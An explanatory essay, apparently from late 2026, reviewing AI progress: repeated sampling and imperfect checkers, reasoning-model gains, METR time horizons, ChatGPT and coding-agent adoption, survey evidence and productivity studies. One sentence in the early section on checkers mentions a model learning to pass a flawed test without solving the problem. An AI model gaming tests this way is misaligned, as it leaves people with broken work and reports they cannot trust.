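More attempts can even do harm, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and passing answers to hard problems are more often wrong. Suppose half of a firm's problems are easy, with a 50% chance per attempt of a right answer and a 2% chance of a wrong one that passes. The other half are hard, with a 1% chance of a right answer and a 5% chance of a wrong one that passes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer that passes loses one, the average score per problem is 0.22 with one attempt and peaks at 0.36 with four.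 It falls to 0.31 with ten attempts and 0.13 with a hundred. By then nearly all the extra answers are to hard problems, and about five in six of those are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from most of the models on HumanEval, filtered them with its original tests, and then ran a much fuller set of hidden tests on those that passed. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they made. If bugs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and zero for some weak models, even if compute was free.

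These results do not apply to formal mathematics, where a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so further attempts can keep helping. The paper also did not test o1, because its experiments only sampled existing models repeatedly. But a poor checker can cause problems in training too, since a model rewarded for passing a flawed test may learn to pass it without solving the problem. The quality of the checker therefore limits the gains from both repeated sampling and training, and good checkers are much scarcer outside mathematics and code.

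### Where o1 beat GPT-4o and where it didn't

OpenAI's own comparison shows that the gains were uneven. All four rows give accuracy on a single attempt, and the last three break down GPQA Diamond by subject.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| Physics | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 |
| Biology | 61.6 | 69.2 |

Narayanan and colleagues gathered the other early evidence and found that o1 improved on GPT-4o in coding, cybersecurity, planning in toy worlds and the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. It improved less in econometrics, practically not at all in English exams or writing, and not at all on a group of tasks that people do worse on if they stop to think.

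This pattern reflects how much of the answer a model can work out. The usual explanation, that reasoning models are good at checkable tasks, is incomplete because GPQA's biology questions are multiple choice and just as easy to mark as the physics ones. But a physics problem can often be solved with a chain of equations, while a biology question more often depends on a fact that the model either has or lacks. Narayanan and colleagues gave the example of translation into a language with little written text, where a model cannot work out an idiom it has never encountered. The results of OpenAI's o3-mini fit this distinction well, since it excelled on the AIME but did badly on SimpleQA's factual questions.

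Reasoning models have two limits. Labs can train them directly only on problems with checkable answers, and longer reasoning helps only when the answer follows from what the model already knows. The first limit should loosen as labs find better ways to score open-ended work, but extra reasoning alone will not fix the second. A model can get around it by looking things up, though o1 at first had no tools for this.

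The lack of tools also explains a third weakness of the early reasoning models, their poor performance as agents. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% with o1-mini, under the same $4 spending limit. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that existing agent software suited the prompting style of ordinary models, and that labs had apparently not yet trained reasoning models with feedback from running code or searching the web. They correctly expected both problems to be fairly easy to solve. METR's time horizon is measured on software tasks that require an agent, and by early 2026 a reasoning model could complete half of those that take people about 12 hours.

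### A new method or a narrow one?

The optimistic reading of late 2024 is that one method was running into difficulties and another took over. In June 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint. Lovely retracted much of this in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3, and argued that progress had become harder to see. Few people do graduate-level science, so hardly anyone notices when a chatbot gets better at it, and many users were still laughing at models that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry".

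AI had improved before in ways that model size didn't measure. In 2022, Chinchilla outperformed a much larger model trained with the same compute, and training GPT-3 to follow instructions made it far more useful without making it larger.

Sceptics also had a precedent in the reinforcement learning that produced spectacular results in Atari games about a decade ago. Many researchers hoped it would lead to general intelligence, but Narayanan and colleagues recalled that those techniques never spread far beyond games, and thought reasoning models were showing similar limits. Pretraining on more data had improved nearly everything at once, whereas the new method seemed to need separate work for each domain, so they expected progress to become patchier and less predictable.

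The comparison with Atari now looks too pessimistic. A game-playing system started from nothing and learned one game, while a reasoning model starts with most of what it learned in pretraining. Mathematics and programming are also much more useful than Atari, so gains in those fields alone would matter a great deal. But the sceptics' point that the gains were patchy has held up. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured was mainly in programming and mathematics, and it did not show up on WeirdML.

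There is little evidence for the stronger sceptical claim that these gains hid a stall everywhere else. Users of Chatbot Arena rated the August 2024 version of GPT-4o well above GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 answered far more SimpleQA questions correctly than GPT-4o did. Neither improvement came from reasoning training. Progress looks slower, but not stalled, on work whose results can't be checked. The pace is hard to measure more exactly because a benchmark of good prose, for example, would need judges who mark consistently for years. Epoch AI named the shortage of long-running benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

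Lovely's account also had a weakness. It cited an MIT paper, which reported that scientists assisted by AI discovered 44% more materials, as evidence that invisible gains were already speeding up science. In May 2025, MIT said the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse, and Lovely added a note saying so. The withdrawal doesn't affect the benchmark gains, but it removes the most striking evidence that they were leading to better science.

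### Tasks that need judgement

For a long time, the most quoted measure of AI progress, from METR, could not show how general these gains were. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, were well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike a lot of human work. METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, partly fixed this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks.

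Two of the new tasks test judgement in work that matters for AI research. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers score. In the other, models grade philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at grading the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

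The same article contains the best evidence of improvement. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the best designs had been "clearly below the bar". This is slightly at odds with the finding that none was useful, but perhaps a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. Most evaluation ideas that people come up with are probably not worth running either, so the change over the year is more informative than the lack of useful designs.

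On this evidence, models' judgement is improving, but from a low base. Nobody can yet say how fast, because two kinds of task scored by one organisation's staff are too little to estimate a doubling time from. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote both of the sceptical papers from 2024, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

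Data from inside the labs suggest a similar gap in ordinary work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the 23% in March, but far below what METR-style benchmarks would suggest. The split between checkable and uncheckable work doesn't explain the results very well. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, although code is the standard example of something a computer can check. Real programming jobs involve unstated requirements and large existing systems, and tests capture only part of what makes the result good.

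Naam (2026) estimated this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used recent models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR time horizons at an 80% success rate, then compared these with success on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He put the benchmark-based horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

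Those minutes understate what the agents can do, because 80% is a demanding standard. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so at a 50% standard their horizon was probably about two hours. Some real tasks may also be impossible as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten were impossible, agents would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten their measured horizon a lot without making them less capable. But a 33-fold gap is too large to explain away like this, so a model's horizon on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how long it can work unsupervised on untidy ones.

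### Was the speed-up a one-off?

Even people who accept that reasoning models sped up progress disagree about whether the faster pace can last. Those who think it can't argue that labs started out using a tiny share of their compute for reinforcement learning. A lab in that position can increase the amount enormously at little cost, but only once.

In the earlier example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. Increasing the further training a hundredfold roughly doubles the total, from $202 million to $400 million. Another hundredfold increase raises the total to about $20 billion, or 50 times as much. If labs scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, the first increase takes eight months. The second requires the whole budget to grow 50-fold, which takes nearly three years at fourfold a year.

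*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used this reasoning to forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Its author calculated that two years at the faster pace would make models' horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend. That gain equals roughly two extra years of progress and would remain even if the old pace then returned. The author also noted that labs had achieved the faster pace without increasing their compute spending faster than before, which suggests that progress depends less on compute than many people had assumed. Another new method could produce a similar gain, but nobody can predict when one will be found.

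Some evidence from 2025 supported the forecast. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that a big increase in reinforcement learning would bring the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that the increase had produced no very large jumps. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that horizons at the 80% standard had grown quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope. The author replied that horizons at the 50% standard showed no clear slowdown and preferred to wait for more models.

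The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026. The time horizon was still doubling about as fast as when the post appeared, and METR found in its assessment of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. It also thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research. If so, the forecast may have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong about overall progress, because research by AI systems would have made up for the shrinking gains from reinforcement learning.

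## Had generative AI found a killer application?

Generative AI had no killer application in 2024, in the strict sense of a use valuable enough to justify the technology's cost. Reasoning models made their largest gains in mathematics and code, and nobody yet knew whether customers would pay much for either. ChatGPT and coding tools were strong candidates, and both grew enormously over the next two years. Several gadgets and features that companies designed around AI did badly.

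### What investors were waiting for

Nathan and Grimberg (2024) also interviewed two optimists for *Gen AI*, the Goldman Sachs report in which Jim Covello was a leading sceptic. One of them, Kash Rangan, who covered software companies for the bank, argued that applications decide whether a technology cycle succeeds. His examples from recent cycles were enterprise resource planning in the late 1990s (software that runs a company's accounts, stock and orders in one system), search and e-commerce in the 2000s, and cloud applications, which customers use over the internet, in the 2010s.

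Rangan was not worried that AI had no equivalent yet, because he thought it was still at the infrastructure stage. In his view, every computing cycle built infrastructure first, then platforms, then applications. He pointed out that a Sun server cost $64,000 in 1997, and that within three years cheaper chips and free software could do the same work for a fiftieth of the price. This made thousands of applications affordable.

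This sequence has no dates. Eric Sheridan, the bank's internet analyst and the other optimist, recalled that Netscape, an early web browser, appeared in the mid-1990s but returns on capital only turned positive in the late 2000s or early 2010s. The mobile internet took six or seven years. Because the range is so wide, an optimist can explain away the lack of a killer application for a very long time.

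Covello asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He said that eighteen months after generative AI was introduced, "not one truly transformative—let alone cost-effective—application has been found". He rejected the usual comparison with the early internet because Amazon could undercut bookshops from the start, whereas AI was a very expensive technology replacing low-wage work. He said he had sat through hundreds of presentations in the early 2000s that correctly described what smartphones would do, and that AI had no such roadmap.

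Covello's most concrete evidence came from his own team. AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than staff could, but at six times the cost. This evidence was likely to become outdated sooner than the rest of his case, because a sixfold gap would close in about ten months even at the slowest rate of price decline that Epoch AI measured. That estimate assumes that most of the cost was the price of using the model, which Covello did not specify, and that his team would have kept using a model of the same quality. Many customers have since moved to agents that use far more tokens.

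To their credit, people on both sides set deadlines:

| Person | What had to appear | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covello | Important uses becoming more apparent, or investors' enthusiasm might fade | 12–18 months | December 2025 |
| Sheridan | Consumer applications at scale, or he could become more concerned | 6–18 months | December 2025 |
| Brook Dane | Something "more profound than coding and customer service chatbots" | 12–18 months | About the start of 2026 |

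Dane, the portfolio manager who feared overspending, set that test in the mid-2024 interview with Goldman Sachs. It was the hardest of the three to pass because it excluded two of the best candidates in advance.

### The candidates in 2024

ChatGPT was by far the most popular generative AI application. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reported that it had 200 million weekly users in late summer 2024, twice as many as a year earlier. OpenAI also claimed that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, but a company with 100,000 staff could count as a user if one small team used them. Most people used ChatGPT for free. Sheridan had listed advertising, e-commerce and subscriptions as the three ways a consumer internet company could earn a return on AI, and in 2024 ChatGPT had only subscriptions.

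Coding tools had far fewer users, but those users paid. In April 2024, Microsoft reported 1.8 million paying subscribers to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. At $10 a month for individuals and $19 for business users, that is roughly $200–400 million a year. In July, Microsoft said Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when it bought the company in 2018. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, reached $100 million in annualised revenue by January 2025. Neither company published figures on how many customers stayed.

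This was a good business, but very small compared with the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend on AI. The tools of 2024 mostly helped programmers work faster, and programmers still checked each suggestion. Covello accepted that AI had shown the most promise in coding, though he said that estimates of the efficiency gains had been falling.

Customer support offered savings rather than new revenue. Rangan cited the business software company ServiceNow, which reported that AI had cut the average time to resolve a customer's problem by 80%. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 agents. But a quick resolution does not necessarily mean the customer got the right answer. That month, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed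 about refunds. Klarna's chief executive conceded in 2025 that cost-cutting had lowered service quality, and the company began hiring people again.

Search looked like the most valuable application because Google already earned so much from it. Covello doubted even this one, expecting AI to help employees find information faster but not to find better information. Google's *AI has transformed the tech industry* recounts that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search for paying subscribers in October 2024 and opened it to everyone the following February. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT received about a billion prompts a day. Google handled about 14 billion searches a day, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*, and many of ChatGPT's prompts were requests for writing or code rather than searches.

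Later figures suggest that AI has added to search more than it has replaced it. Graphite, a marketing firm, found that search engine use did not fall between 2024 and 2025, and that total searching, including searches in chatbots, rose 26% worldwide. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一* reports that an OpenAI executive put ChatGPT's search-type queries at about a fifth of Google's in November 2026, excluding requests purely for writing or coding. Neither source is strong, since Graphite has a commercial interest and the DoNews item is a machine-written brief. If they are roughly right, search is a major use of AI but had not yet taken Google's customers away.

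### Products that stumbled

The Humane AI Pin, a badge with a camera and microphone meant to do many of the things a phone does, went on sale in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong, and by the summer customers were returning pins faster than Humane was selling them. HP bought most of what was left of the company for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins stopped working days later.

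The Rabbit r1, a $199 handheld device, came out in the same month. Its maker promised a "large action model" that would operate apps for its owner. At launch it connected to just four services, including Uber and DoorDash, and reviewers often could not get it to complete an order. Both devices also had hardware problems, such as poor battery life, so their failure wasn't entirely due to AI. But even a flawless r1 would have had to compete with the phone its owner already carried.

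Google and Apple could reach users without selling them a new device. In May 2024, Google began placing machine-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States. Within days, users were sharing a summary that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, taken from an old Reddit joke, and another that recommended eating a small rock every day. Google responded by showing the summaries for fewer kinds of question and relying less on forum posts.

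Even a low error rate produces many bad answers at Google's scale. If summaries appeared on one in ten of its 14 billion daily searches, and one summary in a thousand was badly wrong, Google would publish 1.4 million bad answers a day. Newspapers would report the most ridiculous ones.

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in June 2024. In December, the feature that summarized notifications turned BBC alerts into a false headline that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended news summaries the following month. In March 2025 it postponed a more capable version of its assistant Siri, which it had already advertised.

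AI Overviews recovered at least in reach, with 2 billion monthly users by July 2025, according to a timeline by the marketing agency SimpleTiger (2026). That number is weak evidence of demand, because people see the summaries whether or not they want them.

### Why capable models made poor products

All these products used models that could do the job some of the time. Narayanan and colleagues called the difference between doing a task sometimes and doing it every time the capability-reliability gap, and asked readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. A model that scores 80% on a benchmark might lead the field, but an app that failed to deliver one order in five would soon have no customers.

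The gap widens as tasks get longer, because errors compound. An agent that is 95% accurate at each step completes only about 36% of 20-step tasks correctly if one mistake ruins the result.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To finish the 20-step task 95% of the time, the agent would need to cut its error rate per step about twentyfold, from 5% to 0.26%. Demonstrations hide this problem. A presenter who records three attempts by an agent that succeeds 36% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least one good take, but a customer usually wants the first attempt to work.

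An unreliable agent can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a programming task takes 30 minutes by hand and running the tests takes two. If the agent succeeds 36% of the time, trying it first takes an average of 2 + 0.64 × 30 minutes, or about 21, which saves nine minutes. Unreliable help is worth least on quick tasks like those the Rabbit r1 was aimed at. Booking a taxi takes about a minute on a phone. If checking the agent's booking takes half a minute, trying the agent first takes an average of 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 minutes, or 1.14, which is longer than booking by hand. This doesn't include the cost of a taxi sent to the wrong address.

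The table assumes that the agent never corrects its own mistakes. If it corrects half of them, its accuracy per step rises to 97.5% and it completes 60% of 20-step tasks. If it corrects nine in ten, it completes 90% of those tasks. A coding agent can find its mistakes by running its program and reading the error messages, but a device that has ordered the wrong meal gets no such warning. The table also treats failures as random, but models tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. This helps regular users, who can learn what to avoid, but not someone trying a new gadget.

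Companies had also neglected ordinary product design. Narayanan and colleagues thought that AI developers had expected a general-purpose model would let them avoid the hard problems of software engineering. By late 2024, ChatGPT had two ways of running Python code, each with its own undocumented rules. Developers often have to work out how to make a product reliable separately for each application, so a better model did not automatically solve the problem.

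### Did the applications arrive on time?

Sheridan got his consumer application. ChatGPT's weekly users grew sixfold in about two years:

| Date | Weekly users | Paying subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2024 | 200 million | – |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | – |
| August 2025 | 700 million | – |
| October 2025 | 800 million | – |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million (consumer plans only) |
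| July 2026 | 1 billion | – |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million (including business plans) |

All of these figures come from OpenAI. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, then OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, for March and August 2025. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) gives the figures for February 2026, and Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) gives the latest ones.

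The number of weekly users doesn't show how many people kept using ChatGPT, because new users can replace those who leave. But people were doing more than trying it once. In July 2025 it received 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 25 a week for each of the 700 million users it had in August.

Growth has not been smooth. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It had announced 1.2 billion by 29 September, as ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported, and was still giving that figure in December. ChatGPT's share of the market for chatbot apps also fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data reported by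 Fortune (2026). This shift to rivals is bad news for OpenAI, but it is better evidence that people want AI assistants than one company's growth would be.

Covello's deadline was a closer call. Coding became an apparent use in time, after the product changed. Earlier tools suggested the next few lines of code, whereas a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes an instruction, reads the existing program, edits the files and runs the tests. Claude Code passed $1 billion in run-rate revenue by December 2025, just inside Covello's 18 months. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Run-rate revenue is the latest period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so the February figure means that Claude Code was earning a little over $200 million a month.

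Businesses accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue, and one analysis estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, according to Verity News's report on Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users that February, more than triple the number at the start of the year, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*.

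Dane's test is the only one AI had not clearly passed by its deadline. The most valuable new business was in coding, which he had excluded, and no other specialised use had grown to a similar size. Rangan was right that applications would come, but he had expected them to include some that nobody could yet imagine. The two that grew largest were improved versions of products already on sale when he spoke.

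### What Covello conceded

In June 2026 Covello revisited his 2024 forecasts on Goldman Sachs' podcast *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), with Nathan and George Lee, a more optimistic colleague. He called consumer adoption "magnificent" and much greater than he had expected, and said the technology had made "incredible progress". Nathan recalled that Covello had originally allowed 18 months to two years, and Covello agreed, although the published report had said 12 to 18 months. ChatGPT and coding agents had both met even the shorter deadline.

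By August, he thought AI could become one of the most transformative technologies of our lifetime, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026). Two years earlier, he had disagreed with people who expected it to be the most important invention of their lifetime, and had ranked it below the internet, mobile phones and laptops.

If anything, he was more sceptical of the economics in 2026 than in 2024, because companies had spent so much more. He pointed out that most consumers still used free versions. By December about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users paid, even counting business subscriptions. OpenAI had started showing advertisements to some of the others, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts that revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar per user per year. ChatGPT is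 a killer application in the everyday sense of a product that huge numbers of people want, but it was not yet clear that its revenue could cover the cost of the underlying technology.

### Is coding the killer application?

Coding has the better claim to be a killer application by Rangan's criteria. It has far fewer users than search, but so did enterprise resource planning software. Companies bought that software for a specialised group of employees because it changed how they worked, and coding agents fit the same description. Lee dated the takeoff of coding agents to the end of 2025. On this reading, AI's first killer application arrived about 18 months after Covello said there was none.

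On the evidence so far, however, this meets only the looser half of the definition. The stricter half requires the use to justify the cost of the technology. Dane said in 2024 that coding and customer service alone would not, and spending plans have grown several times over since then. Coding could be a great business and still cover only part of the cost.

It is also unclear how much the customers gain. Covello said that in many ways companies were losing more money putting AI to work than they had been two years earlier, often because their data was too disorganised for agents to use. He thought the whole question was whether businesses "make or save money implementing AI". Even real savings might not last, since competitors can buy the same tools and prices then fall. That is an objection to AI as an investment, but the application still creates value if cheaper software benefits the public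 instead of shareholders.

Some doubters suspect that demand comes mainly from a few technology companies buying from one another. Anthropic's figures offer only modest support for this. According to the research firm Sacra, its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but 21% in the third quarter, and none provided more than 10% over the nine months. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. This growth suggests that customers find the products useful, though in a boom some companies will overspend for fear of falling behind. These figures cover all of Anthropic's products, not just coding.

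The most important doubt for the rest of the economy is whether AI will become as useful in other fields as it is in coding. Lee, an optimist, called coding probably the best application for AI because its results are verifiable, and expected other fields to be harder. Programmers can test an agent's work in minutes and undo it if it fails, but a lawyer or an accountant often has to redo much of the work to check it. An agent therefore needs to be far more reliable before it saves them time.

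## How far had people and firms adopted AI, and did it raise productivity?

Sales figures show that customers wanted AI tools, but not whether the tools saved them time. In 2024, about 5% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while about 40% of working-age adults told academic researchers that they used generative AI. Both figures were probably about right, and they differed because the surveys asked different people different questions. Experiments found that AI made many workers faster at particular tasks, but any effect on the whole economy was too small to detect.

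### Why the surveys disagreed

The Census Bureau surveys a sample of 1.2 million firms. In 2024 it asked whether each firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks, with examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. In February 2024, 5.4% of firms said yes. Later growth rates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that the share was about 5.7% that September.

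In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024. They defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked people whether they used it for their job or outside it. Almost 40% used it for at least one of the two. Among people with jobs, 26.5% used it for work, but only 9% used it every working day.

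The Pew Research Center sampled postal addresses in February 2024 and found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found a similar share, 29%, later that year, which suggests that their online survey was not skewed much toward people who like technology.

| Measure (United States) | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 5.7% (September) | 17–20% (December 2025 to May 2026, broader question) |
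| Employed adults using generative AI for work | 33.3% (third quarter) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Adults using generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% (third quarter) | 61.8% (second quarter of 2026) |

The latest figures for firms come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Those for adults come from two quarterly series by Bick and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The estimates of 2024 use in these series are now several points higher than those in the original paper.

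One reason for the gap is that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers. If 5% of these small firms and 50% of larger ones used AI, only 7% of all firms would use it, but 38% of workers would have an employer that did.

The wording of the question also affected measured adoption. The Census Bureau had asked firms about using AI in production, which did not cover a factory manager who used ChatGPT to write a job advert. In November 2025 the bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and the share saying yes rose from about 10% in September to 18% at the end of the year. Among manufacturers, the new question raised the figure from about 5% to 12%.

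Allen thinks the biggest reason for the disagreement is probably who the surveys sample and whether they count firms or people. Later figures suggest that this explains only part of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% after weighting each firm by its number of employees. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, weighted the same way, found 78%. Weighting closes only about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. Much of the rest probably comes from what respondents count as using AI and how much they know about their firm's use of it. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that their firms use AI.

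The Census Bureau's own surveys differ just as much. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Naming the tasks probably reminded people of uses they had forgotten. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about chatbots specifically and found that 38% of employed adults used them for work.

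Few firms had built AI into their operations in 2024, according to the business survey, which is the better guide to that kind of adoption. The household surveys are better for measuring how many people had found AI useful enough to try, and they show that many had.

### What the early trials found

In the best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tracked 5,179 customer support agents at a software company. The company gave agents a tool that suggested replies during chats. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved.

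Programmers seemed to gain more. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished in 56% less time. But this is a standard exercise, and Copilot's training data probably included many examples. Cui and colleagues ran a more realistic test, giving Copilot to randomly chosen developers among nearly 5,000 at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Those with access completed about 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). According to the review *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), Cui and colleagues stressed how much the gains depended on context. A developer can also produce more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

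### From tasks to the whole economy

The most influential sceptical forecast of 2024 built on these early studies. Its author was Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a share of that year's Nobel prize. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which lets economists estimate the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. The calculation has six steps:

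1. AI could eventually affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks.
2. Firms would find it worth automating 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. This is the average of the 14% from customer support and the 40% that Noy and Zhang found in an experiment with writing tasks.
4. Labour is only part of what a task costs. Acemoglu's results imply a share of about 53%, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.53, or about 14.3%.
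5. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.3% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.
6. The studies covered tasks that are fairly easy to learn, and AI would probably save less on harder ones. Allowing for this reduces the gain to 0.53%.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. A gain of 0.53% over ten years is about 0.05 percentage points a year, which is too small to notice.

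Joseph Briggs, a senior economist at Goldman Sachs, got 9.2% with a similar method. He assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks, and also counted gains from displaced workers moving into new kinds of work. In the Goldman Sachs report edited by Nathan and Grimberg, he breaks down the difference between the two estimates:

| Change to Acemoglu's assumptions | Percentage points added |
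|---|---|
| AI can affect somewhat more tasks | 0.3 |
| Firms automate all of those tasks, not just the ones worth automating within ten years | 4.3 |
| AI saves more on each task | 0.9 |
| Workers who keep their jobs also produce more | 0.8 |
| Displaced workers move to other jobs, including new kinds of work | 2.4 |

About half of the gap comes from the 23% in step 2. Replacing it with 100% in Acemoglu's calculation raises the result from 0.66% to about 2.9%. With the 23% unchanged, basing the cost savings only on the customer support study gives 0.34%, and basing them only on the writing study gives about 1%.

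The 23% is also the weakest number in the calculation, because it comes from a study of computer vision. A company that wants cameras to inspect its products often needs a system built for that purpose, whereas one language model can do thousands of different tasks. Language models also became much cheaper every year, but companies still have to pay people to organise their data and check the output. The right figure for language models was probably above 23%, though well short of 100% within ten years.

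The two forecasts are also closer than they seem. Briggs was describing what would happen once firms had fully adopted AI, and he was "very sympathetic" to the argument that much of the automation would not be cost-effective within a decade. Acemoglu thought the forecasts differed more on timing than on AI's ultimate promise.

Neither estimate includes much gain from AI speeding up research. Acemoglu accepted that AI could change scientific discovery, but expected few if any effects within ten years. The blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the biggest problem with his paper and argues that even a mild change in how scientists do research could double productivity growth. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic partly supports this objection, at least inside AI labs, because it attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems doing AI research.

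Bick and colleagues asked workers how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. By these workers' estimates, AI was saving 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024. The researchers estimated that this could raise productivity by 1.1%, twice what Acemoglu had forecast for a whole decade. Either his forecast was too low or workers overestimated how much time they were saving.

### Experienced programmers got slower

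A trial by METR gave good reason to doubt the workers' reports. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

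Developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger reductions than the developers did.

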